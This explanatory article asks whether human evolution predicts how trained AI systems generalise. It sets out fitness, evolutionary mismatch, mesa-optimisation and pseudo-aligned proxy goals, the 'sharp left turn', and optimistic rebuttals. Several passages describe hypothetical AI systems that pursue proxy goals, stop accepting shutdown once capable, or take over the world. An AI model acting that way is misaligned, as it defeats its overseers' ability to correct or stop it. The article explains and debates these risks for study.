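# Does evolution predict how AI systems behave when their environment changes?

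## Natural selection, fitness and AI training

The evolution analogy, common in writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), compares the process that produced humans with the process that produces AI systems. Natural selection shaped human bodies and minds under conditions that most people no longer live in. Similarly, developers train an AI system on one range of situations and then release it into others. Some AI researchers take the human case as a warning that an AI trained toward one goal may pursue something else once its circumstances change. Others think it gives a much weaker warning, or none. Much of the disagreement is about what "fitness" means and what training does to a neural network.

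### Selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common because their carriers leave more or fewer descendants. For it to occur, organisms must vary, their offspring must inherit the variation, and the variation must affect how much they reproduce. This can happen without foresight or anyone doing the selecting.

Biologists use fitness to measure what selection favours. The online essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* uses a worked example from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. Two genotypes (genetic variants), A and B, start with ten individuals each. Every A individual leaves 3 offspring that live to reproduce, and every B individual leaves 4. After one generation there are 30 As and 40 Bs, so B's share of the population has risen from 50% to 57%. After seven generations there are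 21,870 As and 163,840 Bs, and B makes up 88%. A's numbers have grown more than two-thousandfold, but its share of the population has fallen to 12%.

A very small advantage can cause such a change. In the essay's example, moths in a polluted city have 300 offspring each. If 1% of a light moth's offspring survive, its fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. A dark colouring that raises survival to 1.33% increases fitness to about 4.

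The 3 and the 4 are absolute fitnesses. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) defines absolute fitness as the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle. "Expected" means averaged over chance outcomes, and chance matters a lot. The paper restates a classic result that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of establishing itself in a large population. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance, and usually dies out.

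Relative fitness compares a variant's reproduction with that of its rivals. If A's relative fitness is set at 1, B's is 4/3. Relative fitness is enough to predict shares. If a genotype has share *p* and fitness *w*, and the population's average fitness is *w̄*, its expected share in the next generation is *p* × *w*/*w̄*. For B in the first generation, that is 0.5 × 4/3.5, or 57%.

But relative fitness does not show whether the population is growing. Suppose that conditions worsen and the figures fall from 3 and 4 to 0.75 and 1. B is still one-third fitter than A and still reaches 88% after seven generations, yet the population has shrunk from 20 individuals to about 11. Selection can even cause such a decline. In another of the textbook's examples, some fruiting bushes evolve trunks and spread because they shade their neighbours. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, spend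 resources on wood, and bear less fruit than the bushes did. A person who calls a species an evolutionary success may therefore mean either that its population is growing or that one variant is displacing the others.

Fitness also depends on the time span over which it is measured. Smith and colleagues describe an annual plant that lives through occasional droughts. A genotype whose seeds all germinate at once does best in every good year but goes extinct the first year that its seedlings produce no seeds. A genotype that keeps some seeds dormant does worse in most years but survives. The first genotype can still have the higher arithmetic mean of yearly fitness, but its geometric mean is zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the yearly figures and one of them is zero.

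Offspring are also not the only route by which a genotype spreads. Relatives carry many of the same variants, so an individual who helps a sister to raise young helps to spread them. Inclusive genetic fitness, the quantity that AI writers usually have in mind, measures how well a genotype spreads through its carrier's own offspring and through the relatives the carrier helps. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, restate the rule that bears his name: selection favours a helpful act when

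*c* < *r* × *b*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* the number the recipient gains, and *r* their genetic relatedness, which is one-half for full siblings and one-quarter for half-siblings. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more comes out ahead, because half of three is 1.5. The same sacrifice for a half-sister yields 0.75 and does not pay. To avoid counting any offspring twice, Hamilton credited the extra young to the helper and left them out of the recipient's own total.

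Biologists still argue over the concept of fitness. Wild and West wrote their paper against a proposal to replace inclusive fitness in textbooks with a rival measure. Hamilton treated inclusive fitness as a property of an individual, but *The inclusive fitness controversy* cites other theorists who assign it to a trait or a whole lineage. The claims "humans maximise fitness" and "humans fail to maximise fitness" are therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies which measure of fitness is meant, whose fitness it is, and over how many generations. These disputes don't cast doubt on natural selection.

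### Evolved adaptations in new surroundings

Selection can favour behaviour that fits Hamilton's rule without animals doing the calculation. Wild and West write that, as a useful approximation, selection leads organisms to look *as if* they were designed to maximise fitness. This describes how organisms look, not what happens inside them. The standard statement of what happens inside them comes from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a set of evolved mechanisms. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited and do not calculate fitness.

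Selection in past generations fixed an organism's genes, uninfluenced by the conditions it will meet in its own life. Its behaviour comes from inherited mechanisms responding to present inputs. Some of these mechanisms do direct it towards goals, such as keeping warm, but the fact that selection tends to increase fitness does not mean that the organism is trying to increase its fitness. When its behaviour still helps it reproduce, this is because the present resembles the past in the ways those mechanisms depend on.

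The main example is incest avoidance. Humans appear to have a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in the first years of life. For most of human history those companions were usually siblings, so early closeness was a reliable cue of kinship. In the Israeli kibbutzim, which were collective settlements, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, even though they were suitable partners. The mechanism was working as it always had, but early closeness no longer indicated kinship.

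Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote as an opponent, rejected this way of explaining behaviour. He held that a biological explanation of a widespread current behaviour must appeal to how it contributes to inclusive fitness now. A researcher who followed him would look for a hidden advantage in avoiding one's kibbutz companions. Tooby and Cosmides answered that researchers can always invent such an advantage, and that the real explanation would hold whether or not one existed. Their answer is convincing for the kibbutz, but it leaves open how often inherited mechanisms still serve fitness, which is an empirical question and varies by trait.

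A trait's ancestral environment is the set of past conditions under which it was selected. Critics objected that this idea treats human prehistory as one uniform setting, usually an African savannah. Tooby and Cosmides replied that they meant a "statistical composite" of all the features of past surroundings that affected how well a trait worked, weighted by how frequent they were and how much they mattered for reproduction, rather than a particular place or period. By this definition, each trait has its own ancestral environment, and the one for the eye differs from the one for language.

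Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that raised fitness in the ancestral environment lowers it, or stops raising it, in a new one. *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*, a review for psychologists, attributes mismatch to inputs that have changed in quantity or intensity, or that are no longer connected with fitness as they once were. Authors disagree about whether mismatch must be harmful. In *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, Cofnas (2016) argues that the definition should not require harm. On his account, mismatch occurs whenever a change of environment prevents a trait from producing the effect it was selected for. For example, a mouse that moves to a place without cats no longer benefits from its defences against them, but it is better off. This distinction is easy to overlook when discussing AI, where a system that stops doing what its training rewarded may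 or may not be dangerous.

Almost any modern ailment can be blamed on a mismatch between evolved human biology and modern life, so medical researchers have proposed tests for such claims. In *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) ask for three kinds of evidence: the condition is more common or more severe in the new environment, an identifiable difference between the environments accounts for it, and a known mechanism links that difference to the condition. One of their clear cases involves variants of the gene *APOL1*. These variants protect against trypanosomes, a group of parasites found across Africa, and are common in African populations for that reason. In African Americans living in the United States, the same variants raise the risk of kidney disease. Lea and colleagues found only a handful of single-gene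 cases this clear.

### How training shapes an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The numbers that govern those operations are called parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Training changes the parameters, which start out more or less random and so produce more or less random output.

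The usual method is gradient descent, which repeats the same steps a great many times:

1. The network processes a batch of examples.
2. A formula compares its outputs with the desired ones and gives a single number for the error, called the loss.
3. A calculation works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
4. The program moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

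Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. With *w* = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so the error falls as *w* rises. Training raises *w* by 0.05 times the size of the slope, to 1.8, which reduces the error to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero. In a real network, training adjusts all the parameters together in this way, and nobody knows beforehand what values they will end up with.

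Developers use reinforcement learning for tasks where nobody can supply the right answer in advance. The system tries something, such as a move in a game or a reply to a user, and receives a score called the reward. The learning algorithm then changes the parameters so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely in similar situations, and actions followed by less become less likely. For neural networks, the algorithm is normally gradient descent again, but it increases an estimate of expected reward instead of reducing the loss. Chatbot developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward replies that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

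Loss and reward, together called the training signal, are part of the training procedure. The network usually does not receive them as input while it runs, and in ordinary use nobody computes them. The system's behavior then depends on its trained parameters and its current input. The clear resemblance to Tooby and Cosmides's account of organisms explains much of the analogy's appeal.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. A network trained to recognise cows from photographs taken almost entirely in pastures can reduce its loss by responding to grass as well as to cows. The error may never show on the training photographs, but it will on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Here the system becomes less competent. In a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, the system still performs skilfully in the new situation but pursues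 a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. Suppose a robot is rewarded for fetching a tool that always hangs beside the door. Training could produce a robot that seeks the tool or one that seeks the door, and both would earn the same rewards. Once someone moves the tool, the door-seeking robot will still cross the room competently, but it will go to the door instead of the tool.

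### The standard mapping

An optimiser is a process or agent that searches for options that score high on some measure. AI researchers describe natural selection and AI training as outer optimisers because they shape a system from outside. The resulting system is an inner optimiser if it pursues goals itself, as a person does when planning a journey. An eye is not an inner optimiser, however well it works, because it does not pursue goals.

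| Human evolution | AI development |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training signal (loss or reward) |
| The ancestral environment | Training data and tasks |
| Human motives | The AI system's goals |
| The modern world | Deployment, when people put the system to use |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, relies on this mapping in his essay *AGI Ruin*, where he calls inclusive reproductive fitness the "outer loss function" of human evolution. The usual argument has two premises: evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, and humans did not end up optimising for it themselves. The standard example of the second is contraception. The conclusion is that developers who optimise an AI system for some goal should not expect the system to adopt that goal. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not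 the selection target* disputes both premises, calling the first technically incorrect and the second at least misleading. Other critics object to the mapping itself because they think training and selection are too different to compare.

If both premises hold, humans show that a process that selects on one measure can produce capable agents with other aims. This evidence comes from a single species and establishes only that such an outcome is possible. To infer what AI systems will probably do, we would also need to know that training shares the features of evolution that produced the human outcome.

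## The view that human evolution is a warning

People who see human evolution as a warning accept that humans are a single case, but they argue that the human outcome had general causes that will also operate when developers train an AI system. Their argument developed between 2007 and 2025, from two short essays about biology to a book for general readers.

### Why selection did not instil a desire for fitness

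Yudkowsky wrote both essays in 2007. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he adopted Tooby and Cosmides's account of organisms and illustrated it with a Phillips screwdriver. A designer makes the screwdriver to turn screws, but it does not reshape itself when someone tries it on a flat-head screw, because that purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Similarly, human taste buds exist because ancestors who liked sugar and fat left more descendants, but nothing in a taste bud refers to descendants.

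In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why brains that could plan did not acquire fitness as their only goal. He grants that such a design could work in principle. An animal that wanted only to spread its genes, and knew that starvation would prevent this, would eat without needing to feel hunger. It would have no use for contraception, and would stop eating sweets once they became harmful.

One obstacle to deliberately maximising fitness was a lack of knowledge. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and biologists have only recently worked out many of the ways behaviour affects it. An early human who tried to maximise it would have done so badly.

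The other obstacle was the order in which abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could plan far ahead. No animal could work out that eating fatty food in autumn would help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, so selection favoured brains that found fatty food rewarding at once. When human ancestors later became able to plan, the smallest workable change was to use planning to pursue the rewards they already had. Rebuilding their motives around fitness would have required many coordinated changes, and selection works by small steps. The result was what Yudkowsky called "a thousand shards of desire", for food, sex, status, children, music and much else, each linked in some way to past reproduction.

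This is a plausible explanation of the human case, but both obstacles come from the history of animal brains. Applying it to AI requires a further reason to think training would leave an AI system's goals similarly open.

### From brains to trained networks

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues supplied that argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They count a system as an optimiser only if the objective that guides its search is represented inside it. A trained neural network might do its job without searching, as an eye does, or it might run a search of its own. They call a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". A mesa-optimiser's objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

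They offer a simple model of when training would favour a system that searches. Suppose that a system will face *N* kinds of situation, each needing a different response, and that the training process can apply a total amount of optimisation *P*. Some of this can go into tuning responses in advance, which spreads it over all *N* situations. The rest can go into building a system that does an amount *x* of searching in whatever situation it meets. If that ability costs *f*(*x*) to build, the optimisation applied to each situation is

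(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of search uses up 10 of it. With 5 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives 200 and a system with 20 units of search gives 180. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives 10 and the system with search gives 28, so search is more useful in varied environments. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, which follow fairly simple fixed responses, with humans, who can find good plans in surroundings their ancestors never met. They call their calculation a toy model and admit that several of its assumptions are questionable.

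The model concerns whether a system will search, and leaves open what it will search for. Hubinger and colleagues express the problem in two lines:

*θ*\* = the parameters *θ* whose behaviour *π*<sub>*θ*</sub> scores highest on the training objective,

*π*<sub>*θ*</sub> = the behaviour that scores highest on the system's own objective.

Training compares systems only by their behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same actions.

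Their main illustration is similar to the example of the robot that learned to seek the door instead of the tool. A system earns a point for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. If the system has learned to seek red things instead of doors, the difference appears only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not everywhere.

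More informative data would not always prevent this. In another of their examples, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button and wait ten seconds. A system that values light and a system that values button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, which is a clue that the reward is for the light. But training cannot use this clue to favour one system over the other, because they behave identically.

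Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, where the training environment cannot distinguish many objectives, most systems that perform well will be pseudo-aligned. There is one intended objective and a large number of substitutes. Counting them does not give a probability, because training does not pick objectives at random. The paper therefore also needs reasons why training would lean towards a substitute, or proxy, and it gives several:

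- **Proxies save calculation.** A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation.
- **Proxies can be simpler to specify.** Food and pain are closely connected to what the senses report. Early humans could not observe DNA, so a desire to spread it would have needed an inborn model of what DNA is.
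- **Proxies can come first.** To pursue the intended goal, a system may have to model how its actions affect a proxy and also how the proxy affects the goal. Gradual training may develop the simpler ability and reward it before the other exists.

The second reason is weaker for an AI system whose training data describe the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that machine learning seems to differ from evolution here. They also call their comparison with evolution only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. In 2019 they judged that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and they did not claim to know whether future systems would.

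### The argument in five steps

The warning argument can now be stated without the biology:

1. An outer optimiser selects systems for the results they produce in the training environment. It does not select their goals directly.
2. In a varied environment, this tends to produce systems that plan and so have goals of their own.
3. Many different goals lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, and the intended goal is only one of them.
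4. Greater ability or new surroundings give the system options that it did not have in training, and those goals now lead to different behaviour.
5. The system pursues its own goal, with its abilities intact.

The conclusion is that developers who train a capable AI system toward a goal cannot assume that it will pursue that goal after deployment.

The argument depends most on step 3. If only the intended goal could produce the rewarded behaviour, a system that behaved well in training would have that goal, and new options would do no harm. In humans, wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour until contraception. The same logical point can be made with the maze, without appealing to evolution. The human case adds a real instance in which selection ran for a very long time and produced a powerful planner, but still did not determine its goals.

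Step 2 is uncertain because a trained system might rely on many learned responses and do little searching. Such a system could still fail in new surroundings, but the argument gives less reason to expect it to pursue a wrong goal skilfully.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Yudkowsky added a claim about timing in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of humans. The essay is published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works on these dangers. In his account, farming arrived about 40,000 years into some 50,000 years of modern human development, and humans did not immediately stop serving genetic fitness. Many of the conditions that had tied human desires to reproduction broke down together later, he says, during a burst of technology that included contraception.

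An observer who checked at any point before that burst would have found the link between desires and fitness mostly sound. Yudkowsky expects AI developers to be misled in the same way. They cannot safely train a system in situations where it would kill them if it were misaligned (had goals other than those intended), so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on the results carrying over to dangerous ones. He thinks they will get only one attempt at this, because a failure in dangerous conditions would leave nobody to try again.

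In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expects that some AI system will begin to generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. He expects that its good behaviour will not generalise along with its abilities, and he calls the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn".

Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in many games and simulations to pursue an objective described in English. They teach the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that the systems will accept being shut down. They discourage strip-mining in the game *Minecraft*, so that the systems will limit their effects on their surroundings. The systems also learn to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system's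 abilities improve sharply. It still reasons accurately, as it was trained to, but it no longer accepts being shut down.

Soares and Yudkowsky attribute the difference to an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. Many unrelated tasks reward the same habits of accurate reasoning, because those habits work almost everywhere. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training corrects, but training does not correct a goal that is wrong only in situations the system has not yet met. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many directions, without the slide determining their goals. Growing ability can even undo earlier training, since a system that reasons well will notice that being shut down would prevent it from achieving almost any goal.

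The asymmetry is real but limited, because training also corrects a wrong goal whenever it leads to behaviour that scores badly. The only differences that survive are those that training never exposes, as in step 3. The argument from wells and free parameters does not establish how many dangerous differences remain after long and varied training, which is an empirical question. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

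Soares thinks that AI systems' good answers to moral questions are only weak evidence against his view. He writes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this does not make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to remove its own hunger once it understands genetics. He admits that most of the advance evidence he expects has already arrived, so people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AI systems passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He also concedes that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and adjust how they train AI systems.

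Yudkowsky gives less weight to the differences between evolution and gradient descent. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent passes more information into a network than natural selection passes into a brain. He answers that evolution is the only known case of an outer optimiser producing general intelligence, and that critics rely on cases where this did not happen. Being the only known case makes evolution relevant, but it does not show which features of evolution caused the outcome.

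### Would people choose fitness if offered it?

A common objection is that humans did not turn out so badly by evolution's standard, since most people care about their children and many want to have them. Soares answered in 2022 by distinguishing two claims. The modest one is that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly give it up for other things. The strong one is that if an AI system valued human good only in the way that humans value genetic fitness, the future would contain little that humans care about.

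Soares supports the modest claim with thought experiments. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that better serves the same evolutionary functions, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food. The offer includes an adjustment that exactly cancels any loss of attractiveness to partners. A person who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. A fitness maximiser would also gladly accept a harsher version, in which you die at once and your atoms become a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible.

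His answer about children uses the same method. If children could move their minds from biological bodies to computers, leaving their DNA behind, few parents would think that this destroyed almost everything worth caring about. Parents love the children themselves, whose genomes have so far come along with them. People can therefore care about their children without being fitness maximisers.

These cases are convincing evidence of what people ultimately want, but they do not measure how far modern behaviour has moved from what would maximise fitness. A person who refuses all of these offers may still raise a large family. Soares himself accepts that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would probably have produced it already.

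To support the strong claim, Soares further argues that two goals which agree under ordinary conditions tend to diverge when a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme. An AI system whose goal was something close to human happiness might, given enough power, achieve that goal in a way that involved no happiness at all. Soares believes this claim but calls it less obvious than the modest one.

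Some critics reply that natural selection never wanted anything, so humans cannot have gone against its wishes. Soares agrees but does not find this reassuring, because human wishes might likewise be too confused for a powerful AI system to treat as clear goals, and the system might not pursue them even if they were clear. Others suggest that AI systems will operate among other agents and so face the pressures that made humans kind and honest. Soares called this wishful thinking in 2022 but left his argument for later.

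### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to that argument in material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to their online *Resources for Chapter 4*, the chapter, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers what AI systems will want, why training would not remove the wrong wants, and how gradient descent differs from natural selection. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Soares summarised the book's analogy using food. The gap between what ancestral humans enjoyed and what was good for them was small, he said, but it became large once people could manufacture fast food. He thinks that, for the same kind of reason, the helpfulness of present AI systems probably will not carry over to the future.

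In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, one of the online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they do not expect kindness to arise in AIs as it did in humans. Human ancestors benefited from appearing friendly and honest. Genes that produced real friendliness were a simple way to create that appearance, partly because a small genome has to specify a whole brain. A model trained by gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly-sounding text without real friendliness. In their view, a system can predict what friends say without being a friend, just as it can predict what drunk people say without being drunk.

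They add that evolution would probably not produce human values again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish. Most existing species lack human values. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs. Developers who built an artificial hunter-gatherer world to train AI systems should therefore not expect human values to emerge from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn about biological analogies in general. They think gradient descent differs too much from natural selection to say, as was tempting in early 2023, that language models had reached the stage of an insect or a small mammal. They advise using even narrow analogies "with care".

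This advice is in some tension with Yudkowsky's earlier impatience with critics who raised such differences. The positions are compatible if evolution supports only the lesson that selecting for results does not determine a system's goals, and does not predict which goals will appear. But the differences might also affect how often goals diverge from what was selected for, and by how much. Yudkowsky and Soares use the differences to argue that AI systems will lack human kindness, while a critic can use some of them to argue that developers have more control than evolution had.

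### How far would goals drift?

Kaj Sotala, whose essay on genetic fitness disputes the usual premises, distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from the analogy. The weak conclusion is that a goal instilled in one setting may produce different behaviour in another, though how different is unknown. The strong conclusion is that human evolution gives good reason to expect an AI system to depart from its intended goal so far that the goal becomes unrecognisable. Sotala accepts the weak conclusion but rejects the strong one, arguing that humans still mostly do what their ancestors did, such as making art, seeking status and wanting children, though in new forms and proportions.

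A defender of the analogy replied to him that the argument needs only the weak version. Some drives, such as the one behind blinking, practically fix the behaviour. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave a person to reason out what to do, so the same drive can produce unprecedented actions when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could eliminate a disease. Then, within a short time and without acquiring any new drive, people learned to make vaccines, set up international bodies and wiped out smallpox. Similarly, an AI system that pleased people because they could switch it off might act very differently once they could not, even with the same goal.

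Sotala answered that the ancestors would have understood the campaign against smallpox. They hated disease too, and a story about magicians who ended one forever would have made sense to them. He thought people would generally be happy with the result if AI systems extended their goals to new situations in that way.

His answer shows that unfamiliar actions can serve familiar goals, but it compares modern humans with their ancestors, who had the same drives. AI developers are in the position of natural selection, which shaped those drives from outside. Continuity of goals helps developers only if the system had the right goals to begin with, because a system that had learned a proxy would keep pursuing it.

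The weak conclusion does not by itself imply catastrophe, because an unknown amount of drift could be small, or people could notice and correct it. The argument for catastrophe also requires that the system will be powerful enough to do irreversible harm and that nobody will be able to correct it in time. Yudkowsky argues for both premises, but the evidence for them has to come from facts about AI and the people who build it.

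The drift may also be more predictable than the word "unknown" suggests. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between a pessimist named Doomimir and an optimist named Simplicia, Simplicia agrees that rewarding a system for something does not guarantee that the system will want it. But she thinks that aliens who had studied early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun instead of gene frequencies, and that researchers who studied training closely enough might make similar predictions about AI systems and choose their methods accordingly. Doomimir agrees about the aliens, but says they could also predict what today's language models will come to care about, and that it would not be helpfulness or honesty.

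## The view that humans stayed close to what evolution selected for

Two essays from 2023 argue that human evolution is a reassuring case. They look at how things turned out, while people who treat human evolution as a warning look mainly at what humans want. About 8 billion people are alive, and most still want sex, children and the respect of their neighbours, much as their ancestors did. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by Jacob Cannell, argues that humans are an enormous success if we count the copies of their genes. Kaj Sotala argues that selection never gave humans a single target that they could abandon.

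### Counting copies

Cannell measures success by something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score of over 10,000. He thinks Soares is wrong to dwell on the fact that people do not think about fitness, because that is a detail of the design and only the score matters.

Cannell does not give the counts behind this figure, but a rough check supports it. With 8 billion people alive, the claim requires a typical great ape species to have fewer than 800,000 members. Chimpanzees and western gorillas, the most numerous of the other great apes, number in the low hundreds of thousands, and the rarest orangutan species has fewer than a thousand members. A species of 200,000 would put the human score at 40,000. The comparison somewhat overstates human success, because people have reduced ape numbers by hunting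 them and clearing their forests. But most of the human lead arose after the invention of farming, when people had already left the conditions in which they evolved, and this supports Cannell's case.

Humans rank differently on other measures. Many insects outnumber people. A commenter on Cannell's essay proposed total body mass, by which only cattle rank above humans, and only because humans breed them for food. Cattle should make us cautious about counting copies, because a species can score very highly while another species controls its life.

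Cannell developed the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an October 2023 dialogue with the pseudonymous critic TekhneMakre. He argues that people have spent about 10,000 years reshaping the world to suit what their brains pursue, which is only a proxy for fitness, and that the resulting world still scores very highly on fitness itself. He concludes that any difference between the proxy and fitness had little effect overall.

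He suggests thinking of two goals as two directions in which an agent could push the world. An agent that pushes it 10 units at 60 degrees to the intended direction still moves it 5 units the intended way, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one-half. A perfectly aimed agent that can push only 1 unit achieves less, so great ability can make up for imperfect aim. But if the angle exceeds 90 degrees, the agent moves the world away from the intended goal, and a stronger agent does more damage. The past growth of the human population shows that the angle has been favourable so far, but not that it will stay the same when people gain new abilities, which is what the warning argument is about.

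### Extinction as the test of failure

Cannell also changes the standard mapping by comparing evolution to the whole technology economy, including AI research, instead of to the training of one network. Researchers try many designs and copy the ones that work, so ideas for AI systems spread somewhat as genes do, though faster, because a researcher can combine ideas from many earlier papers at once. The AI systems correspond to human brains, and humanity's interests correspond to fitness. Failure means a score of zero, which for AI is human extinction. For evolution, it would have been a species that became intelligent and then died out because its members stopped reproducing.

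Cannell deliberately sets this bar low. He would count even a future with a few million humans as a partial success. When a commenter guessed that the future would achieve about 1% of what evolution could have got from humans, Cannell replied that this was no failure. He argued that the richest people own about $100 billion of the perhaps $100 trillion that one person could conceivably own, and nobody says they have failed at being rich. He added that the usual arguments for AI catastrophe predict that AI will kill everyone, not that people will miss 99% of the possible benefits.

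The reply is fair to those arguments. But it means that, under his standard, a future that people would welcome counts the same as one in which a small population survives in poor conditions. The human case therefore offers little reassurance to someone who worries about the second outcome.

Cannell's mapping also depends on there being many AI systems. In a large population, some individuals can fail badly without much effect on the total. He says in the dialogue that the comparison would no longer hold if the first AI system to pass some threshold of ability suddenly took over the world. He likens this to a single medieval person gaining control of the world by powerful magic. He gives the resulting world a 50% to 90% chance of still doing reasonably well by the standard of genetic fitness, and admits that this leaves a high risk of disaster. He considers such a takeover unlikely, but in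 Soares's story of the sharp left turn, the trouble starts with one system whose abilities improve suddenly. Part of their disagreement is therefore about the way powerful AI will arrive, and the size of the human population is not evidence about that.

Cannell also argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find traces of earlier species that built a civilisation and then vanished, such as the ruins of cities built by ancestors of the elephants. As far as he knows, there are no such traces.

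Observer selection weakens this evidence. If humans had died out, nobody would be here to study the question, so anyone who asks it will find that their own species has survived so far. Cannell accepts this about humans, but replies that other species on Earth could have failed long before us without preventing our existence, and we could have found their remains.

That reply works only if other species got far enough to fail. A commenter suggested that the ruins may also be missing because intelligence like ours is very rare, or because the first species to acquire it changes the world so much that no second case follows. Suppose 90% of species that reach this stage die out. If ten had reached it before us, the chance that all ten survived would be one in ten billion, so the lack of ruins would be strong evidence against the 90% figure. But if none had reached it, there would be no ruins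 whatever the failure rate. Nothing in Cannell's essay indicates that any earlier species came close, so we can infer little about the danger from the missing ruins.

### A gene that wins while its species shrinks

In his comments on Cannell's essay, TekhneMakre had first objected to the measure of success. He argued that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the population's total size. He described a gene, A, whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. A second gene, B, has the opposite effects. Selection eliminates B and spreads A to every member of the species, even if this drives the species to extinction.

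Some invented numbers make the first case concrete. Suppose that an individual without gene A leaves 1.05 offspring when the gene is absent, and that carriers leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers. Offspring inherit their parent's version of the gene. Let *p* be A's share of the population, and suppose that the gene's harmful effect multiplies everyone's reproduction by (1 − 0.2*p*). The average number of offspring is then

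1.05 × (1 + 0.05*p*) × (1 − 0.2*p*).

The harmful effect falls equally on carriers and non-carriers, so it doesn't change the ratio between them, which grows by 5% each generation. For gene A to spread from 1% of the population to 99%, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 188 generations. With a starting population of 1 million, the results are roughly as follows.

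| Generation | Share with gene A | Average offspring | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.05 | 1,000,000 |
| 78 | 31% | 1.00 | 14,600,000 |
| 94 | 50% | 0.97 | 11,600,000 |
| 139 | 90% | 0.90 | 440,000 |
| 188 | 99% | 0.88 | 1,400 |

The population grows until gene A's share passes about 31%, then shrinks faster and faster. Gene A succeeds by relative fitness, because its carriers do better than their rivals throughout. But it fails by absolute fitness, because the number of carriers falls from 10,000 to about 1,400.

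Like the example of the bushes that evolved trunks, the model is a counterexample to the claim that selection within a species always increases the number of copies, but it does not show that humans have failed. Shares within a species always add up to 100%, so a whole species can neither succeed nor fail by this measure. Relative fitness measures which humans are outcompeting which others, but Cannell is comparing humans with other species. TekhneMakre also noted that the two measures nearly agree while a species has room to grow. They diverge once it has filled its surroundings, because one variant can then gain only if another declines.

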